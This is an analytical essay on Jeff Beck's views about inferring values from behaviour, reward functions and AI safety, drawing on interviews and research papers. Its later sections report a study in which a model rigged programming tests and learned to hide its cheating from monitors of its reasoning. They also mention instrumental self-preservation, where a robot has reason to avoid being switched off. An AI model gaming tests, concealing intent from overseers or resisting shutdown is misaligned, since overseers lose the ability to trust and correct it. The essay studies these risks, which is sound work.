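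This works only because the example fixes the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella at 3 in all weathers. If the inconvenience to the second person is 0.75 in the rain and 12 in the dry (people dislike carrying an umbrella on a sunny day), the average before the forecast is still 3. After the forecast it falls to 1.41, so the second person takes the umbrella too. The two will then agree after any forecast, as long as both interpret it in the same way. Beck's claim is therefore right if values can depend on the state of the world without restriction. In practice, observers get around this by making assumptions about what people can reasonably value.

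Active inference agents also act to gain information, which makes their values harder to infer from behaviour. In the simulated foraging problem of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the agent is uncertain about the hidden state of the food, and being at a food source resolves that uncertainty. Minimising ambiguity therefore drives the agent towards food, even apart from its preferences. Someone who saw it move there couldn't tell whether the movement reflected a preference for food or served to reduce uncertainty.

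### Asking people, and where the numbers come from

When two people disagree about what to do, Beck's remedy is for them to keep explaining to each other which facts led to their choices until each has a reasonable model of how the other forms beliefs. Any disagreement that remains is about values.

Earlier in the same interview, however, Beck calls self-report the least reliable form of data in a psychology experiment. Experimenters build an accurate model of how someone made a series of decisions, but when they ask the person why, they get a reasonable-sounding explanation that contradicts the model. Beck uses this to argue against basing AI on language, but it also counts against his remedy, which starts by asking people why they favour an action.

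The two positions can be partly reconciled. People may be poor judges of why they acted but still be able to say how likely they think rain is, and an observer can check that kind of answer against their other choices. Beck also mentions experiments that give people two cues about the same thing, such as one visual and one auditory, and change which is more reliable from trial to trial. People weight each cue by its reliability, as if they were doing the Bayesian calculation. For simple perceptual tasks like these, an experimenter who controls the evidence can work out roughly what someone believes without asking, but no comparable method exists for beliefs about politics or medicine.

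Beck would rather face these difficulties than write reward functions by hand. In chess or go the reward is obvious, because you win or lose. For a self-driving car that has to hit either a squirrel or a cat, most people would choose the squirrel, so an engineer might enter −10 for the squirrel and −50 for the cat. Beck says someone more or less made those numbers up. Nearly everyone agrees that hitting the cat is worse, but that doesn't determine how much risk the car should take to avoid the squirrel. With −50 for the cat, the car will run a risk of up to 20% of hitting a cat to avoid certainly hitting a squirrel. With −20, it will run a risk of up to 50%.

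He also thinks that there is no normative way to choose a reward function, "barring divine intervention". Preference distributions have the same problem, since someone had to pick 0.9 in the feeding example, and 0.93 would have led to a different action. If anything, active inference is more sensitive to the choice. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't affect an agent that maximises reward, but it does affect one that matches a distribution. If the rewards of −10 for a dead squirrel and −50 for a dead cat were read as utilities in nats, a dead cat would be about $10^{17}$ times less probable than a dead squirrel. Inferring the reward from behaviour at least bases the numbers on something other than the engineer's judgement.

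### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Beck relies on simplicity to find objects and to recognise agents, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that simplicity can't pick out an agent's values. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour fits an agent that pursues a reward perfectly, an agent that has the opposite reward but always chooses the worst action for achieving it, and an agent that wants nothing and merely has those habits.

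Choosing the simplest description doesn't help much, because these descriptions are about equally long. Turning the perfect planner into the perfectly wrong one takes two minus signs. The true description of a person, with real values and a particular set of biases, is probably longer than any of them, so an observer who chooses the shortest description is likely to miss it.

Beck can still use simplicity to decide whether something plans, but the same test can't identify the goals of those plans unless the observer also assumes how good the planner is. Orseau and colleagues could infer their moving triangle's goals because they had assumed that an agent heads sensibly for a balloon. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption, that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. A chess beginner who keeps losing her queen in the same trap violates this assumption,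 and an observer using the method would infer that she wants to lose it.

### When knowing the beliefs is enough

The other half of Beck's remedy, the step from known beliefs to values, has better support. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when that step succeeds. They study the scores a person gives an AI's behaviour rather than the person's own actions. In one of their motivating cases, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching on video sometimes gave it a good score when it was only in front of the ball. If you know they believed the hand had grasped the ball, you can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

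Their model assumes that a person values a few features and adds them up, weighted by how strongly they believe each is present. In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

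Stories 2 and 4 together give a value of 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 3 then gives 1 for scariness, and story 1 gives −2 for rule-breaking. Four scores are enough because there are four unknowns and the rows are independent. Three would be enough if you already knew, for example, that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

In general, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the map from a person's values to their feedback, $\Lambda$ the map from those values to the true worth of each course of events, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of values the observer considers possible. The ambiguity that remains is

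$$\Lambda(\ker\mathcal{E}\cap\mathcal{V})$$

The kernel, $\ker\mathcal{E}$, contains every change to the values that leaves the feedback the same. The ambiguity is the effect of those changes on the true worth of events, and it is zero when they have no effect.

In another example, a code reviewer never notices the security flaw in one of the samples. The feedback then contains no information about flaws, and an observer could conclude that the reviewer likes them. Adding a sample with a flaw that the reviewer does notice removes the ambiguity. This works even though the reviewer still misjudges the first sample, because the observer knows about that mistake.

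The same reasoning solves the umbrella problem. If you know that someone puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and will accept up to 2 points of inconvenience to carry an umbrella, you can work out that getting wet is 10 points of inconvenience to them. The 0.2 is hard to know. Lang and Forré accept that no one can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and they show that a less exact model will do if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but they haven't tried it. They also assume that the observer knows every score exactly, which is more than anyone learns from watching people act.

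### What happens to an agent and what it wants

Even when an agent's beliefs are known, its steady state may reflect what happens to it more than what it wants. The literature on the free energy principle tends to treat the two as the same. Friston and colleagues write that preferences define agents by the states they expect to occupy and tend to frequent. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) makes the more careful claim that a system in a steady state will look as if it were minimising risk and ambiguity. Equating what happens to an agent with what it wants does no harm for a body that keeps itself at 37 degrees, but it works less well for people. Beck's first example of what a steady state of human decisions would include is the number of people going hungry, hardly any of whom chose to.

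Beck could reply that the mathematics can allow for circumstances. In the maximum caliber formula from his paper with Ramstead, the observer starts from known physics and measures how far the behaviour departs from it. For a single outcome, the inferred reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it happens and how often it would have happened anyway. Suppose someone is fed 80% of the time. If they would have been fed 50% of the time without trying, the inferred reward for being fed is 1.39 nats higher than for being hungry. If they would have been fed 80% of the time anyway, the difference is zero. If it would have been 90%, the difference is −0.81, which suggests they are trying to eat less.

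The same record thus supports three different answers, depending on a baseline that the record doesn't contain. Beck and Ramstead partly acknowledge this when they say that boundary statistics belong to an object in a particular environment. Recording actions as well as outcomes helps, because someone who spends all day looking for food probably wants it. An experiment like the one Kenton and colleagues describe, which changes what the actions lead to, would help more. Neither reveals much about wants that an agent can't act on. For example, prisoners who can't influence a locked door would appear indifferent to whether it is open.

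## What Beck says about AI autonomy and the goals of AI systems

An agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour, but the builders of an AI system seem to avoid this problem because they choose the goal themselves. Much of what Beck says about AI risk depends on this. His main remarks come from the two conversations with Tim Scarfe that Machine Learning Street Talk published in December 2025 and January 2026. In the second, Scarfe asks how policymakers should make sense of the competing claims about AI, and Beck answers after warning that the question is well outside his expertise.

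### Why Beck doesn't expect AI to go rogue

Beck thinks systems trained only to predict have no intentions. He says people deny these systems beliefs and intentions largely because they know how the algorithms work, and the algorithms can only predict. He readily attributes intentions to Scarfe, but admits this may be because he doesn't know how Scarfe works and assumes that Scarfe works as he does. The argument fits his view that an agent is something that plans internally. It doesn't cover systems that choose actions, which are the ones he wants to build.

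Beck told Machine Learning Street Talk in January that he doesn't believe in a Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity, because AI was "not that advanced" and because people specify the goals of these systems and will probably go on doing so for a very long time. He also expects people to keep reviewing the systems and to release them at first only in fairly restricted domains. He thinks we will probably be okay as long as people specify the objective function and understand it, since the algorithms "simply do what they are told".

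Beck worries more about people. A malicious person could use AI to build something like a computer virus that takes down the internet. A careless person could ask an AI to end world hunger, and it could do so by killing everyone. Beck calls this a real possibility and would blame whoever specified the goal so naively. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) supports him on how hard such mistakes are to avoid, calling it an open problem to write a reward function that produces the right behaviour in all the conditions a physical machine will meet.

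The hunger example makes Beck's position less reassuring than it sounds. Only rebellion seems unlikely to him, but an AI that kills everyone because of a badly worded goal does as much harm as one that rebels, and blaming a person for that outcome doesn't make it less likely.

A system may also acquire aims that nobody specified, because they help it achieve the aim it was given. A robot that has to move boxes can't move them while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals, and Beck doesn't discuss them in either conversation. Building the system on active inference wouldn't obviously get rid of them. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) found no instrumental goal that active inference couldn't describe, though it adds that nobody has a precise list of these goals to check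 against.

Beck's third worry is that people will stop thinking. If AI does everything, people could end up as "reward function selectors" who look at outcomes and say which ones they like. He imagines couch potatoes who watch television and occasionally complain about the chips. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people are too curious about how the world works. He compares AI to the tractor, which took most people out of farming and left them free to do things they found more interesting. He admits that his optimism comes more from his view of humans than from his view of AI, and that the tractor comparison may not hold in a hundred years.

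### AI that only predicts

One way to avoid giving an AI the wrong goal is to give it no decisions to make. In the December conversation, Beck describes using AI systems as oracles. A person asks what would happen if they did X, the system predicts the outcome, and the person decides whether to do something else. (The transcript also has Beck calling AI systems "completely illegible". Its speaker labels are unreliable, though, and the next sentence reads like a reply, so the remark may be Scarfe's.)

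Beck likes the safety of this arrangement but thinks it gives up too much, because people want artificial agents that can make decisions on their behalf and an oracle can't do that.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has promoted predictors without goals as a route to safe AI, faced the same objection when he spoke to Robert Wiblin in 2026. He accepts that people want agents and are building them. In the short term, he proposes using the predictor as a guard. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause various kinds of harm, and the guard blocks the action if the probability is too high. This keeps some of the automation Beck wants, and the guard needs no goals.

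However, an oracle is easy to turn into an agent that plans, because it already works out the consequences of actions. A short program could query it about a thousand possible actions, score the answers and carry out the action with the highest score. Whoever writes the program has to decide how to score the answers, which brings back the problem of specifying a goal. An AI that only predicts is therefore safe only while its users want to keep making the decisions.

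### A human in the loop

Beck's second option is to let the AI propose actions and have a person approve them. He doesn't work this out in detail, and it scales poorly. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 83 hours, more than ten people can do in a working day. If a guard like Bengio's sends the reviewer only the riskiest 1%, one person can finish in 50 minutes, but nobody sees the harmful actions that the guard misses.

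The option also conflicts with what Beck wants for people. He says it would be a bad outcome if our only role were to sit around making sure that the AIs weren't going rogue. Yet one of his reasons for not worrying about rogue AI is that we will always keep an eye on them. The more autonomous the systems become, the more monitoring people will have to do.

### Changing the present a little at a time

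The third option is Beck's own, and he calls it the safe way to improve things. It starts from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method he uses to infer a reward function from behaviour.

1. Estimate the steady-state distribution over actions and outcomes that human decisions now produce.
2. Compute the reward function that would lead to this distribution, and give it to the AI. If the method works, the AI imitates human decisions, or at least achieves the same results on average.
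3. Change the distribution over outcomes slightly, for example so that fewer people go hungry.
4. See what happens before changing anything else.

Beck doesn't say how to measure "slightly". A natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which active inference already uses to measure risk. If the present share of people in some condition is $p$ and the new target is $q$, the departure from the present is

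$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Change | Departure from the present, in nats |
|---|---|
| Hunger falls from 9% to 8% | 0.0006 |
| Hunger falls from 9% to 0% | 0.094 |
| The yearly chance of a global catastrophe rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |

Ending hunger at once is a change about 150 times larger than reducing it by one percentage point. An AI told to end world hunger would have to bring about a world unlike any we have data about, where it might do almost anything. The proposal is attractive because a small change keeps the world much like this one, so if something goes wrong, people have a chance to notice it before they take the next step.

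The last row is less comforting, because making a catastrophe a hundred times more likely counts as a smaller change than feeding one hungry person in nine. The measure is an average, so it gives little weight to rare events, however bad they are. Waiting to see what happens wouldn't help much either, because at 1 in 10,000 a year the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen during any reasonable trial.

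The protection also covers only the listed outcomes. Suppose the list includes the share of living people who are hungry but nothing about deaths. The AI can reduce hunger from 9% to 8% by feeding people or by letting about 1.1% of the population die, all of them hungry. Both methods give the same departure of 0.0006 nats. Adding the death rate would reveal the second method, but there is always another outcome that nobody thought to add. Beck wanted to avoid goals written by hand, but the list is partly such a goal.

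He might answer that the original distribution includes actions as well as outcomes, and that people don't normally reduce hunger by letting the hungry die, so an AI that had to keep to the normal human mix of actions wouldn't either. This is a real safeguard, but it limits what the AI can achieve. It is hard to see how the AI would reduce hunger by doing only what people already do, but if it may do new things, the record of human actions no longer protects anyone. Beck describes the result as either mimicking human behaviour or achieving the same outcomes, which are different requirements.

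Another difficulty is that the method starts from present conditions, including their inequalities. Suppose a quarter of the population has a hunger rate of 30% and everyone else has a rate of 2%, which gives 9% overall. A reward function that reproduces the present would reward the AI for maintaining both rates. The small change to 8% doesn't have to help the people who need it most, since the AI can achieve it by cutting the better-off group's rate to about 0.7% and leaving the other group's unchanged. The hungrier group may also have had the least say in the decisions that the method copies.

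Beck could fairly reply that the present is only a starting point, and that the changes are meant to correct it. But someone still has to choose the changes, and the behavioural data don't determine which ones to make. That person would judge each step by whether they liked the results. This takes more thought than complaining about the chips, but it is still selecting a reward function.

### The cat in the warehouse

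Beck's best example of how an autonomous machine should behave is a warehouse robot whose model covers forklifts, boxes and workers. A cat walks in, and the model contains nothing like it. The robot continuously tracks surprise, so it detects the sharp rise and stops.

The robot then sends a picture to a server with a large bank of models. The server returns seven or eight candidates, perhaps several kinds of cat and a dog. The robot watches the animal for a while, keeps the model that predicts it best and sends the others back. Beck describes this as knowing what it doesn't know and phoning a friend. The approach also saves computing power, because the robot carries only the models it needs for its own warehouse.

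A month later, in January, Beck says that a robot that just stops when it sees something new is "no good". If it comes across a beach ball, it should poke it, as a child would. The two examples seem opposed but are compatible, since the warehouse robot stops only until it has found out more. Beck knows that poking is riskier than watching. The most informative experiment might be to kick the ball as hard as possible, so he would test the robot in a virtual world first. He would also put AI systems that run laboratories under safety constraints, in case the best test of a hypothesis turned out to be a nuclear explosion.

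The threshold for surprise determines how well stopping works. Suppose the robot makes ten observations a second and stops whenever one falls in the least likely ten-thousandth of what it expects. Even with a perfect model, it will stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. If it stops only for the least likely billionth, false alarms fall to about one every three years, but it may no longer stop for a cat asleep among the parcels.

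Stopping when surprised also doesn't protect against a bad goal. If someone rewards the robot for clearing the aisles quickly and forgets to mention fragile goods, it will crush a box of glasses exactly as it predicted, so surprise won't make it stop. The warehouse design protects against gaps in the robot's knowledge of the world, but Beck's main worry about AI systems themselves is the goals people give them.

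### Helping people without replacing them

The Noumenal Labs white paper presents this kind of autonomy as part of a larger aim, which is to build machines that improve our understanding of the world and our ability to act in it, "without replacing or displacing us". Ramstead and colleagues also want machines to act like little scientists that form hypotheses, design experiments and discover the physics of their surroundings by themselves. It isn't obvious what this leaves for human scientists to do. Beck's remarks about tractors suggest an answer, since he doesn't mind if machines replace human labour as long as people go on understanding things. The white paper therefore emphasises explanation. Its machines would divide the world into the same objects as we do, so that people could follow their reasoning and learn from it.

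Ramstead and colleagues call this shared way of representing the world a prerequisite for "authentic alignment" between humans and machines. The claim is sensible, since a machine with no concept of a cat can't be told to avoid cats. But shared concepts don't guarantee shared goals. Two chess players understand the board in the same terms and want opposite results. Shared concepts make it easier to see what a machine is trying to do, but people still have to give it good goals.

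### Planning inside a language model

Beck's claim that predictive systems have no intentions rests on knowing how they work, so by his own standard, checking it requires looking inside them. Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal computations of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one study, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

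This is planning in an ordinary sense, because the model had candidate endings available in advance and the ending shaped the words before it. It is less than the tree search in Beck's examples, because nothing here shows that the model worked out the consequences of each ending and compared them. The model had also been trained further to be a useful assistant, so it wasn't purely a predictor. But there is no reason a pure predictor shouldn't plan, since working out where a line of a poem is going makes the next word easier to guess.

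Beck's statement that these algorithms can only predict is true of what they were trained to do, but we can't infer from it what happens inside them. He makes this point himself with the example of the closed box. Predictive training therefore doesn't rule out planning, though Beck can still say that planning a rhyme is a long way from having intentions about the world.

### Do AI systems do what they are told?

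The evidence is stronger against Beck's other claim, that AI systems simply do what they are told. Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and the agents sometimes find ways to pass without doing the task.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes rigged the tests instead of writing working code. It often wrote out this plan in its reasoning. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough training with this penalty, the model went on cheating but kept the intention out of its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to conceal anything.

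The result is also relevant to Beck's expectation that people will monitor these systems closely. The model kept cheating after the penalty, but anyone who relied on its written reasoning to detect the cheating would have caught less of it.

Beck can reasonably reply that the model was doing what its training had rewarded, not rebelling. A system trained on a score will learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score, and it will learn to keep quiet about cheating if admitting it is penalized. Beck had already named careless goals like these as a danger.

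The reply saves his claim by changing what "told" means. In January, it meant that people specify the goals, but now it means that people set up a training process and the goals are whatever comes out. Even a reward that says exactly what its designers meant may not produce the goal they had in mind because, as Beck himself says, different values can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward for clearing obstacles, and every obstacle in training is a box. A robot that has learned to remove boxes and one that has learned to remove anything in its way will earn the same reward, so their builders can't tell them apart by the score. If a cat later gets in the way, only the second robot will try to remove it.

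Beck's reassurance had two conditions, that people specify the objective function and that they understand it. The reply keeps the first only in a weaker form and gives up much of the second. To meet the second, builders would have to find out what a system had learned to pursue, by looking inside it and testing it in situations its training didn't cover.
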